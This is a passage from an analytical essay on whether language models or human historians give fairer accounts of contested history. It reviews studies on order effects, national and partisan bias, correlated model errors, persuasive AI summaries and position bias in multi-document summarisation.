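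Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, got a different result. In two experiments on a case about money stolen from a company safe, with 221 and 332 participants, people gave more weight to the later evidence, whether or not they had stated a provisional view halfway through. The paper's review of earlier mock trials lists both primacy and recency effects. The direction of the effect varies with the study's design. Expertise and training offer limited protection against order effects. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) found recency effects among auditors, whose job is to weigh evidence, and *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found that recency effects persisted despite training meant to help people understand the task.

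People also misjudge sources even when shown how reliable each one is. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, participants acted as though sources that were right 55 per cent of the time were right 62 to 73 per cent of the time, according to a model fitted to their choices. They also gave the first of six sources about 27 per cent less weight than the last. A reader who treated the five texts on Dresden this way would rely too much on a poor book, and even more if they read it last.

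Historians have one advantage over the people in these experiments, which is that they can reread their sources, as the one who turned back to the novel did. Engel and colleagues showed participants each piece of evidence once and did not let them go back to it. Historians also usually write long after their first reading. Order effects are probably smaller in a finished book than in a mock trial, though nobody in these studies measured them in books.

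### Who won the Second World War?

People learn their own country's side of a history over years, far longer than the afternoon they spend on an assigned side in a laboratory experiment. Roediger, Abel and colleagues (2019), in *Competing national memories of World War II*, asked 1,338 people in eleven countries what percentage of the war effort their own country had contributed. The average answers from the eight Allied countries surveyed added up to 309 per cent of the victory.

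They then asked the same people to divide 100 per cent among the eight Allies and "other countries". Most claims dropped sharply, as these figures for three countries show.

| Share of the Allied victory credited to | By its own people, asked alone | By its own people, with the other Allies listed | By people in the ten other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union (Russian respondents) | 75% | 64% | 20% |
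| United States | 54% | 37% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 51% | 29% | 19% |

Even when the other Allies were listed, the shares of the victory that each nation gave itself added up to 191 per cent. Shares of one victory cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the total proves that somebody is biased. No single row proves this, because there is no agreed way to divide up a victory. Ignorance does not explain the result well, since most national groups got about 90 per cent of a basic quiz on the war right, and the Russians, who claimed the largest share, had the highest average score.

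Roediger and colleagues suspect that people mostly count what comes to mind, which is what they learned at school. Consistent with this, listing the other countries cut the average claim from 40 to 25 per cent, so part of the bias came from not thinking of those countries. Abel, Umanath and colleagues (2019), in *Collective Memories across 11 Nations for World War II*, similarly found that when people named the war's most important events, they agreed on many but often added some that mattered only to their own country.

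The low figure that outsiders give the Soviet Union is harder to explain by national pride. More than a million Soviet soldiers died in the Battle of Stalingrad alone, compared with about 417,000 American soldiers in the whole war. In *Study finds people overestimate their own country's contribution to World War II*, Roediger told PsyPost he was surprised that the other nine countries generally shared the American view. Films and television may have spread that view to people with no loyalty to America. The survey was also in English and came from an American university, which may have affected the answers. A repeat in German, Italian and Japanese gave similar results, but nobody repeated it in Russian, Chinese or French. So a reader can have a biased view of the war without being loyal to the side it favors, simply from having seen more of that side's story.

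Direct studies of how historians' nationality affects the credit or blame they assign are hard to find. A good one would give historians from several countries the same documents on, say, the outbreak of the First World War and ask each to divide the responsibility. Roediger and colleagues offer only two quotations. The American historian Doris Kearns Goodwin, writing about the war economy, said it was no exaggeration that America "won the war abroad". The British historian Richard Overy wrote in 1997 that few would now dispute that the Soviet war effort was the most important factor in Germany's defeat. Overy was crediting a country other than his own, and reporting an agreement among specialists that the British public in the survey clearly did not share. Two quotations are very weak evidence, but they suggest that reading the archives can make historians less attached to their own country's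 version of events.

### Professors and presidents

Party loyalty among experts is better documented, because Americans regularly ask scholars to rank the presidents. Joseph Uscinski and Arthur Simon studied rankings of presidents from William McKinley, who took office in 1897, to George W. Bush. According to their abstract, which Washington Monthly reprinted, academic raters placed Democratic presidents ten places higher on average than Republican ones. They also favoured Democrats more than non-academics did, including viewers of C-SPAN, the TV channel that broadcasts Congress.

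A gap of ten places might not show bias, because the Democrats may have been better presidents. The comparison with C-SPAN viewers therefore matters, but the political scientist John Sides, writing in the same magazine, questioned it. Viewers may use different criteria from academics, or know less about what a president can do. Sides cited research by Bryan Caplan, who found that the American public, compared with experts, greatly overestimates the influence of the president and Congress on the quality of public education and moderately underestimates their influence on the budget. Allowing for people's ideology and self-interest did little to close these gaps. Someone who blames presidents for bad schools will rank them differently from a professor who doesn't, even if both vote the same way. Sides was still quite ready to believe that the academics were biased, but he argued that comparing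 them with the public can't separate bias from knowledge.

Comparing experts with one another isolates bias better, because they all know the subject. Rottinghaus, Eady and Vaughn's *Presidential Greatness in a Polarized Era* (2020) did this with a 2018 survey of political scientists who study the presidency, and found that party and ideology altered their ratings, "albeit slightly". Rottinghaus and Vaughn repeated the survey with 154 experts in 2024. WHYY's *In historians' Presidents Day survey, Biden vs. Trump is not a close call* (2024) reports that conservatives ranked Joe Biden, then in office, 30th out of 45, moderates 20th and liberals 13th. Yet all three groups ranked Donald Trump in the bottom five, and conservatives ranked the Democrat Bill Clinton slightly higher than liberals did.

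Conservative and liberal experts placed Biden seventeen ranks apart, a large gap for people judging the same man from the same public record. This is probably close to the worst case, because he was running for re-election at the time and the archives of his presidency were closed. The published ranking put him 14th, almost exactly where the liberals had him. An average over experts reflects the politics of whoever answers the survey, and adding more experts with the same politics won't correct that bias. Uscinski and Simon found less evidence of a Democratic advantage in a 2005 Wall Street Journal survey that gave liberal and conservative academics equal weight.

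Some of the movement in these tables comes from the scoring method, not politics. C-SPAN asks historians to score each president on nine qualities and then overall, and it averages all ten scores. Public Seminar objects that the overall score largely repeats the other nine, so the average counts the same opinions twice. Ranking by the overall score alone would have moved about two-thirds of the presidents in the 2021 survey, most of them by one or two places, and would have dropped Richard Nixon and Jimmy Carter by four places each. A party effect of two or three places is therefore no bigger than the effect of choosing how to calculate the score. Greatness also has no correct value to check the rankings against. Retrodiction tournaments, in which people estimate verifiable facts about the past, would avoid that problem.

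### One historian or a whole profession

All these studies measure individuals or averages of individuals, but historians rarely settle questions by relying on one person's judgment or averaging several. Journal editors normally send an article to other specialists before publication, and these reviewers can ask for changes or advise against printing it. After publication, rival historians have good reason to look for its weak points. For example, readers of Donald Worster's account of the Dust Bowl can also read Paul Bonnifield's, and a third historian can compare the two.

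How much it helps to average several historians' judgments depends on what kind of errors they make. Suppose each historian's error has a personal part and a part that the whole group shares. Averaging n historians divides the variance of the personal part by n, if those parts are independent, and leaves the shared part unchanged. Historians who all went to the same schools or vote for the same party will therefore keep whatever bias they have in common, and their agreement will make it look better supported. The Soviet reviewers who guarded the approved story of Popov are an extreme example.

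Peer review also checks sources less thoroughly than its reputation suggests. A reviewer can say that an argument is implausible or overlooks an important book, but seldom has time to visit an archive and compare the footnotes with the documents. A team of historians did that with David Irving's books only because of a libel case.

Joint textbook commissions try to reduce the shared part of the error by choosing people who don't share it. Historians from two countries with a bitter past work out together what schools in both should teach. Germany and Poland have had such a commission for decades, and Włodzimierz Borodziej, a historian of the 1944 Warsaw Uprising, chaired its Polish side from 1997 to 2007. France and Germany went further and produced a shared textbook. Some 500 French and German pupils asked for it at a youth parliament in Berlin in January 2003, and the first volume came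 out in 2006, with the same content in both countries. Because each side can veto a caricature of itself, a commission is well placed to write an account that both would accept. However, the easiest way to settle a disputed sentence is to leave it out, and groups not represented on the commission, such as a minority in either country, have no veto.

Anyone who claims that a model is less biased than "people" has to say which people. A historian with ten minutes and a web browser is a fairly weak comparison, as Wineburg and McGrew found, while a profession that has argued over the same archive for fifty years, across several countries, is a much stronger one. It is also hard to show that a model improves on that profession, because a good part of what the profession has concluded is already in the model's training text.

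## Have models and people been compared directly?

A few researchers have given models and people the same task with historical material. Most of the people were students, survey volunteers or Wikipedia editors rather than historians, though one study included about twenty history professors and doctoral students. The studies tested smaller parts of writing a history, such as labelling a period or summarising an event for readers. None of them asked both models and people to write an account of a contested history from the same sources.

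### Labelling 106 decades

Fabio Celli and Georgios Spathoulas made the most direct comparison in *Cultural biases of large language models and humans in historical interpretation*. They gave three models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and three Italian students the same instructions and the same 106 descriptions. Each description was about 300 characters long and covered one decade of a state's history. The states range from the Roman kingdom to modern Mexico and China. According to one description, in the 1170s the emperor Shizong gave land to Jurchen farmers in northern China, who preferred to let Chinese farmers work it while they drank.

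The annotators assigned each decade to a phase of a historical cycle. In one version of the task, they chose from five labels: growth, impoverishment of the population, overproduction of elites, state stress and crisis. These come from structural-demographic theory, which explains unrest by the relations between a state, its elites and everyone else. In the other version, they chose from rise, apex and decline, three labels taken from the investor Ray Dalio's account of empires. The same models did both versions, but a different group of three students did each one.

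Celli and Spathoulas measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which counts only the agreement that goes beyond chance. For each decade, take every pair of annotators and find the share of pairs that chose the same label. With three annotators this share is 1 if all agree, 1/3 if two agree and 0 if none do. Its average over all the decades is P. Then suppose the annotators had picked labels at random, using each label as often as the group really did. The agreement expected from that, Pₑ, is the sum of the squares of the labels' shares. Kappa is then:

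κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

| Task | Three models | Three students |
|---|---|---|
| Five labels, 106 decades | 0.330 | 0.091 |
| Three labels, 106 decades | 0.228 | 0.253 |
| Five labels with a suggested sequence, 93 decades | 0.274 | 0.258 |

The models did much better in only one row of the table, and even there they didn't agree very often. If all five labels had been equally common, a kappa of 0.330 would mean that two models chose the same label 46 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for two students. (The labels were not equally common, so these percentages are only a guide.)

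In the rerun with 93 decades, Celli and Spathoulas told the annotators to start from a standard sequence of phases and change it where the descriptions required. The students' kappa nearly tripled, the models' fell, and the gap almost closed. In earlier work with the same kind of material, three people given both the sequence and a training session reached a kappa of 0.455, higher than any in the table. Much of the students' disagreement therefore seems to have come from being new to the scheme.

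Celli and Spathoulas attributed more of it to personal bias, such as political opinions. The experiment can't separate bias from confusion, and some of the students' comments suggest confusion. The students found the three-label scheme hard to apply to Rome because the descriptions were full of wars and contained little about the economy. With only three annotators on each side, replacing one person or model might also have changed the result.

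All three models came from American companies, which may partly explain why they agreed. Celli and Samal asked three American and three Chinese models to describe five countries at fifty-year intervals from 1600 to 2000. The Chinese models tended to attribute elites' power to force, and the American models to wealth. Answers from models from the same country correlated at 0.46 to 0.82, while those from American and Chinese models of similar size correlated at 0.19 to 0.54.

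Nationality may not explain all of this gap, because each model answered only once and the data are noisy. One of the low correlations, 0.34, is between the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and a version of R1 that the American company Perplexity had modified to remove censorship. Those two models' answers also correlated at just 0.27 on the size of each country's territory, a question that leaves little room for interpretation.

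### China in the 1960s

Celli and Spathoulas tested for bias using a single decade, the 1960s in China, when the Cultural Revolution began. All the students and Gemini called it a crisis or a decline, while GPT-4 and Claude called it growth or rise. Celli and Spathoulas count "crisis" and "decline" as Eurocentric because structural-demographic theory and, they say, Chinese historians describe the decade as a phase of growth in which a new culture brought people together.

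This is a poor test, because a student who answered "decline" was repeating the description. The description mentions "political and social chaos", says that the period led to "greater economic and educational decline" and adds that millions suffered purges, persecution or killing. The negative view is also not especially European. In 1981 the Chinese Communist Party passed a resolution that blamed the Cultural Revolution for the heaviest losses since the founding of the People's Republic.

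The instructions also make the result hard to interpret. In the five-label version, the decade after a crisis must be growth, and Celli and Spathoulas' table of phases gives China in the 1950s as an example of a crisis. An annotator who labelled the 1950s that way had to label the 1960s growth, whatever the description said. GPT-4 and Claude may have passed because they followed this rule, and the students may have failed because they forgot it. The students put one crisis directly after another eleven times, compared with three times for the models. The rule can't explain why the two models also chose "rise" in the three-label version, where a decline may last for several decades. They may have applied the theory more faithfully than the students did, but that is different from being less biased about China. No historians took part.

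The China question also shows that higher agreement doesn't always mean less bias. The students agreed perfectly on it but were all biased by Celli and Spathoulas' measure, while the models disagreed and two of them were not biased. Yet *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic subjects, takes the higher agreement among large models as a sign that they could help in "minimizing subjective bias in historical analysis".

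### Why agreement is not fairness

Agreement among models, like agreement among historians, is weak evidence if they share the same errors. How weak it is depends on how closely the errors match. Suppose that n judges, human or machine, each estimate something, and that each judge's error has variance s², a measure of how widely the errors spread. Suppose also that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) shared terms of size rs², divided by n²:

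variance of the average = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the judges' errors are independent, their correlation r is 0, and averaging ten judges leaves a tenth of the original variance. For illustration, ten judges leave 19 per cent of it if their errors correlate at 0.1, and 82 per cent if they correlate at 0.8. Adding more judges never brings the variance below r times the original.

By the same formula, a panel of n judges is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Several researchers have recently measured r for language models on tasks with known answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Ten runs of smaller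 models were less accurate, and their errors were less similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that more accurate models share more of their errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions from a prediction website and found the highest correlation of all.

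| Panel | Correlation of errors | Variance left | Worth this many independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges (illustrative) | 0.10 | 19% | 5.3 |
| Ten judges (illustrative) | 0.80 | 82% | 1.2 |
| Ten runs of small models, Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 29% | 3.5 |
| Nine models, Kohli | 0.39 | 46% | 2.2 |
| Three leading models, Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 71% | 1.4 |
| Three models, Spiro | 0.77 | 85% | 1.2 |

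People's errors are probably less alike than models', though the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds, but these come from other research on other questions. Part of the models' correlation of 0.77 also comes from how Spiro measures error, since two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to everything would have identical errors without sharing any bias. Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for models. But the "right" answer in that test was the majority view of the same pool of people, which favours the human panels.

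None of these tasks was historical, and for many historical disputes nobody can calculate r because there is no agreed answer to measure errors against. A high kappa among GPT-4, Claude and Gemini could mean that each model interprets the sources well or that all three learned the same account. A reader who asks three chatbots about a disputed border and gets the same answer from each has probably learned little more than they would have from one.

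### What readers take from a summary

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whole texts, rather than labels, on 1,912 American readers. The texts covered the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and the student protests of 1968 that led American universities to set up departments of ethnic studies. Some people read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries that GPT-4o wrote either with no political instructions or with a deliberate liberal or conservative slant.

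The readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. Shu and colleagues scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after GPT-4o's ordinary summaries. The difference, 0.14 standard deviations, is statistically significant but small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random reader of GPT-4o's summaries would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time. The deliberately liberal summaries had twice the effect.

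Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ordinary summaries had no significant effect on liberal, moderate or conservative readers when each group was analyzed separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, so this doesn't contradict the overall result. But a further statistical analysis gave moderate support for there being no effect within the groups, so the overall result is tentative. The deliberately liberal summaries moved all three groups.

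Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show which text was biased. The same gap would appear if GPT-4o leaned left and Wikipedia were neutral, if Wikipedia leaned right and GPT-4o were neutral, or if both leaned the same way by different amounts. Every participant read one version or another, so no group's opinions could serve as a baseline. Even a baseline wouldn't show which text was biased, because someone who learns true facts about why the workers went on strike may reasonably become more sympathetic to strikes. To find that out, somebody would have to check both summaries against the evidence about the 1919 Seattle strike.

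Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans. This makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to two texts, but it doesn't show that the summaries departed from the evidence.

In PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, suggests that the effect probably depended on most readers knowing little about the events. He would have expected no effect for the attacks of 11 September 2001, because most people already have firm views on them. Contested histories are usually familiar only to the people who contest them. If Karell is right, a slanted summary of the dispute over who invented radio would have little effect on a Russian who grew up learning about Popov, and a larger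 effect on a reader who had never heard of him.

The same team had already tested how much people learn from such summaries in two experiments, one with 193 people and one apparently with the same 1,912 readers (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025, *Generating the Past*). In the smaller experiment, people read about the Seattle strike in either a blog post by experts at the University of Washington or a summary by ChatGPT. In both experiments, those who read the AI's text scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on factual questions, a much larger effect than the one on opinions.

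The smaller experiment gave the AI an advantage, because Karell and colleagues included the test questions and their answers in ChatGPT's instructions. In the larger one, they drew the questions from facts that appeared in every text, and the effect was the same size. They suspect the effect arose because the AI summaries were easier to read, since their sentences were shorter than Wikipedia's.

Readers learned the facts at least as well from the politically slanted summaries as from the ordinary ones. Someone who reads a slanted history may therefore correctly feel better informed than a Wikipedia reader, without noticing the slant. Karell and colleagues chose Wikipedia because people actually use it, and they say they don't consider any source unbiased, including Wikipedia.

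### The Habermas Machine

Writing one text that people on both sides can accept is a harder task. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind compared a model with human mediators at this, though on present-day politics rather than history. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

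Each member of a small group writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these rankings in a simulated election to choose a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to write a revised version.

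Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and had one member of each act as mediator. The mediators had training and could earn a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. The groups still chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers allowed for length. The mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the machine would outperform a professional mediator.

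Tessler and colleagues also had 155 outsiders rate the statements. The raters found the machine's statements clearer, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Tessler and colleagues accordingly write in their summary that the machine's statements were perceived as fairer. But the machine's ratings did not differ significantly from the amateurs' on whether a statement fairly summarised the opinions or whether it included the minority's view. These two ratings come closest to measuring even-handedness.

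A separate analysis measured how far each statement leaned towards each side. Where people disagreed, the minority made up 29 per cent of the group on average, and the machine's first statements gave the minority's opinions a weight of 0.29. After the members criticised these statements, the weight rose to 0.36. The first statements therefore met the standard of representing views in proportion to the sources supplied, and the criticism moved them towards an account that each side would accept.

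Neither standard protects against false claims. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine doesn't check facts and that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. If five people each brought one of the five texts on Dresden, the machine might well give most of the weight to the four inflated death tolls. The revision step also needs people who can object, and many parties to a historical dispute can't because they are dead.

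### Exam candidates and professional historians

Two tests from 2026 used newer models and actual history questions. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the Polish school-leaving exam in history for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Every model scored at or above the 94th percentile of the candidates, who averaged 44 per cent. An experienced examiner gave most of the models' essays nearly full marks.

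The questions the models got wrong matter more for contested history. One was which of three documents was written first. Four models failed it on every attempt, although they recognised the documents. On other questions too, models tended to reason from what a source said and overlook when and why it was written. Trzoss and colleagues call this "source decontextualization". The school pupils Sam Wineburg studied did something similar with the Lexington documents.

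Some of the essay titles stated a claim that candidates were supposed to dispute, for example that wars with Turkey did most to cause Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4 argued for such claims two-thirds of the time. Newer models were not always better. Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly disputed the claims in 78 per cent of its essays, but its successor Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 33 per cent. Essays that argued the wrong way lost an average of only 0.01 points out of 15, so the problem was not visible in the marks. The exam board publishes only overall results for the human candidates, which don't show whether 18-year-olds argue for such claims less often than the models.

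Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, set a much harder test and did include historians. Six historians wrote 400 questions about the imperial examinations, which China used to select officials for some 1,300 years, and 10,891 criteria for marking the answers. None of the 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored above 29 out of 100 on the three main types of question. About twenty history professors and doctoral students answered questions for comparison, some from memory and some with books.

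The best models were competitive with the historians at historical reasoning and at writing essays in the style of the period. They were far worse than historians who had books at explaining terms and answering factual questions. Gao and colleagues conclude that models are better as assistants than as independent scholars. Their comparison suggests the models' main weakness was precision, which matters in a dispute like the one over radio, where much depends on a few dates.

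The models were weakest at the skill closest to synthesis, bringing together the views of different scholars, which Gao and colleagues call viewpoint integration. Most models met between 2 and 12 per cent of the criteria for it, and the best met 23 per cent. The evidence is thin, because only 97 of the 10,891 criteria concern this skill, and Gao and colleagues compare models with historians by type of question, not by skill. They also used DeepSeek-R1 to mark the answers. Its scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.77, but it was also one of the models tested and scored near the top.

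Gao and colleagues discarded any question too contested for them to define stable criteria for a good answer. This made the marking more reliable, but it removed the questions most likely to show whether historians or models treat rival accounts more fairly.

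## Does the order of the documents change the account?

A historian with Bonnifield's and Worster's books on the Dust Bowl can read either one first and return to it after the other. A language model receives both as one sequence of tokens, so a person or a program has to choose which book comes first. If that choice alone changes how much each book influences the answer, the model has position bias. People show order effects too, at least in mock trials. A model's order effects come partly from how engineers build it, and they are easier to measure because the same model can read the same documents again with no memory of the last attempt.

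### How several documents become one input

The software around the model joins the texts end to end, typically with the developer's instructions first, then the documents, each under a number or a title, and then the user's question. The model splits this input into tokens and represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes numbers from other tokens into a token's list, taking more from the tokens it calculates to be relevant.

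In the usual design, a token can take information only from itself and the tokens before it. This is called causal attention, and developers use it because they train the model to predict the next token without seeing it. If Bonnifield's book comes first, the model can use it when processing Worster's, but not the reverse. The model also uses a position encoding to track how far apart tokens are, and the common kinds weaken the link between distant tokens.

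Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that position encoding favours recent tokens, while causal attention favours early ones, and more strongly with every layer. To see why early tokens gain, suppose there are three documents, each one token long, and each token takes equal amounts from itself and every earlier token. After one layer, the second token is half document 1, and the third is an even mix of all three documents. In the second layer, the third token again takes a third from each token, so document 1's share of it rises to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 61 per cent, while document 3's falls to 11 per cent.

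With enough layers of this kind, nearly all the influence would go to the first token, which doesn't happen in real models. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the difference to a third feature, the residual connection. Each layer adds the result of attention to what the token already held, instead of replacing it. In simplified form, with λ as the weight of the attention step:

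new value = (1 − λ) × old value + λ × attention average

Setting λ to 1/2 in the example with three documents gives the last row of this table.

| Share of influence on the last token | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

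The middle document now has the least influence. In a real input, the question usually comes last, so the last document gains less than it does in this example. Herasimchyk and colleagues found that their theory closely matched the measured influence of each token in 30 combinations of model and dataset.

This U-shaped pattern exists before training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, measured it in a 24-layer network with random weights, and found it both with and without position encoding. Training the network on billions of tokens left the overall U in place and added sharp peaks where one document ended and the next began. Each document also had a smaller U of its own, so the opening of a source may count for more than its middle. This could matter when a historian puts an awkward concession in the middle of a book. Chowdhury warns that the influence measured here doesn't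 directly show how accurately a model uses a passage, and that training can work around the pattern.

Training text can add to the bias. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. The networks neglected the middle of the list when the match was always first or last in the training lists, but not when it was equally likely to be anywhere. Ordinary text is lopsided in a similar way because journalists put the main point at the top, so a model trained on a lot of news may well learn to rely on openings. But that pattern applies to sentences within one article, and it is mostly a guess whether models carry it over to whole documents pasted one after another.

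### From lead bias to "lost in the middle"

Researchers knew about position bias in news summaries long before chatbots, and called it lead bias. It was so strong that copying an article's first few sentences often scored better than a summarisation program. In *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024) argued that relying on the opening is a fault only if people summarising the same article don't do it too. They traced each sentence in human and model summaries to its place in the article. GPT-3.5 stayed close to the human pattern on three collections of texts. On the fourth, which called for one or two sentences about articles of up to 286 sentences, the models relied on the opening far more than people did. Someone who wants a one-line answer about who invented radio may therefore get more position bias than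 someone who asks for a page.

The best-known result on document order comes from question answering, not summarization. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. Models did best when that document came first or last, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when it was in the middle. Researchers called this effect "lost in the middle".

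Newer models have mostly overcome position bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 20 documents, placing the relevant one in five different positions, and asked 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for a very small model. Two points is about ten questions out of 500, and the best and worst of five positions would differ a little by chance. Some models had larger gaps in Arabic, including DeepSeek-V4 at 6.2 points. However, the other 19 documents in each set were irrelevant, so the test measures how well a model finds a source. A writer on a contested history has several relevant sources and has to decide how much of each to use.

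Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, came closer to that problem. They used 25 sets of 90 tweets, with 30 tweets from each of three groups: African-American English, Hispanic-aligned Language and White-aligned Language. Seven models wrote five-sentence summaries of each set, once with the tweets mixed and three times with them sorted by group, with a different group first each time. They measured how similar each summary was to each group's tweets, on a scale where 1 is the highest similarity, and calculated the gap between the scores of the best- and worst-represented groups.

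The average gap was 0.04 when the tweets were mixed and between 0.09 and 0.14 when they were sorted by group, and the summaries generally favored the group that came first. They were equally well written in every order, so their quality would not have alerted a reader to the bias. Most of the effect came from older models such as BART. The newest model, Claude 3 Opus, had hardly any position bias. Its gap was 0.05 or 0.06 in every order, reflecting a slight bias toward the White-aligned tweets, which its summaries always matched most closely.

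Olabisi and Agrawal also found no position bias in summaries written by people, but those people read only the mixed tweets, never a sorted set. The models showed no position bias on mixed tweets either, so the finding doesn't show that people are less affected by order than models.

### Forty sets of articles on abortion

*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on rival accounts. Ma collected 120 articles about abortion from American news outlets, including the New York Times, the Associated Press and The Hill, and labelled each by hand as supporting abortion rights, opposing them or neutral. Ma then sorted the articles into 40 sets of three, each with one article of each kind, all of similar length.

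Ma gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast commercial model from Google, every set of three articles in all six possible orders, which produced 240 summaries. The instructions asked for a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that "fairly represents all sides". If the model had followed them perfectly, an article's position in the order would not have affected its influence on the overview.

Ma compared each summary with its three source articles using three automatic measures:

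- ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps.
- BERTScore uses a language model to match each word in one text with the word closest to it in meaning in the other, so it can credit a paraphrase.
- SummaC estimates whether the article supports the statements in the summary.

Measured by BERTScore, articles of all three kinds were closer to the summary when they came first. Position accounted for 7.2 per cent of the variation in scores (η²) for articles supporting abortion rights, 7.1 per cent for neutral articles and 3.8 per cent for those opposing abortion rights. Scores for articles in second and third place did not differ reliably. Position had no significant effect on ROUGE-L or SummaC scores, although its effect on ROUGE-L was close to significance for articles supporting abortion rights.

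Ma's explanation is that the model adopts the vocabulary and line of argument of the first document it is given. This is plausible, and would be serious for a contested history. A summary that describes the Dust Bowl in Worster's terms, as a failure of commercial farming, could include all of Bonnifield's facts and still favor Worster's interpretation. But a higher BERTScore could also reflect an extra clause of background from the first article. The differences in BERTScore were only 0.02 to 0.04 points, and it is hard to tell whether a reader would notice them. The language model used to compute the score also handles only 512 tokens at a time. Ma describes splitting long articles to fit this limit for SummaC but not for BERTScore, so BERTScore may have compared the summaries mainly with the articles' openings.

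The statistics also have a weakness. Each article appears in six summaries, and Ma treats the six scores as if they came from six unrelated articles. This could understate or overstate the evidence for an effect of position. Some articles are probably easier to summarise closely than others, wherever they stand, and mixing them together would hide part of the effect, so the true effect would be clearer than Ma reports. But if the first article has a big advantage in a few sets and none in the rest, treating all 240 scores as unrelated overstates the evidence, which comes from only 40 sets. Comparing each article only with itself in other positions would resolve this without any new summaries.

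The three results come from the same summaries, so they also aren't independent confirmations. When a short summary leans towards the first article, it tends to reflect the other two less.

### News from the left, centre and right

Four months later, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, reported no order effect. Their collection has 742 articles on 181 news events, and each event has at least one article each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, as rated by the ratings service AllSides. They tested 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model summarised each event four times, once with the articles in random order and once each with a left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning article first.

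Huang and colleagues scored the summaries on five measures:

- the share of sentences with a neutral tone;
- the gap between the most and least represented political leanings;
- the distance between the mix of leanings in the summary and the mix in the sources;
- the share of people, places and organisations from the sources that the summary names;
- how well the summary preserves the sources' attitude to the main ones.

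For each model and measure, tests compared each of the three fixed document orders with a random order. None of the 195 tests found a significant difference, and the average difference was tiny, at 0.061 standard deviations.

That is surprisingly few significant results. If order had no effect, and each test compared two unrelated groups of events, about ten of the 195 tests would have come out significant by chance. The published figures suggest that the tests, like Ma's, treated the summaries as coming from unrelated events, even though the same 181 events appear under every order. Differences between events would then hide any small effect of order.

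But it doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Ma's test results imply that the first position had an advantage of about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations over the others, and 181 events are enough for even an insensitive test to detect an effect of that size.

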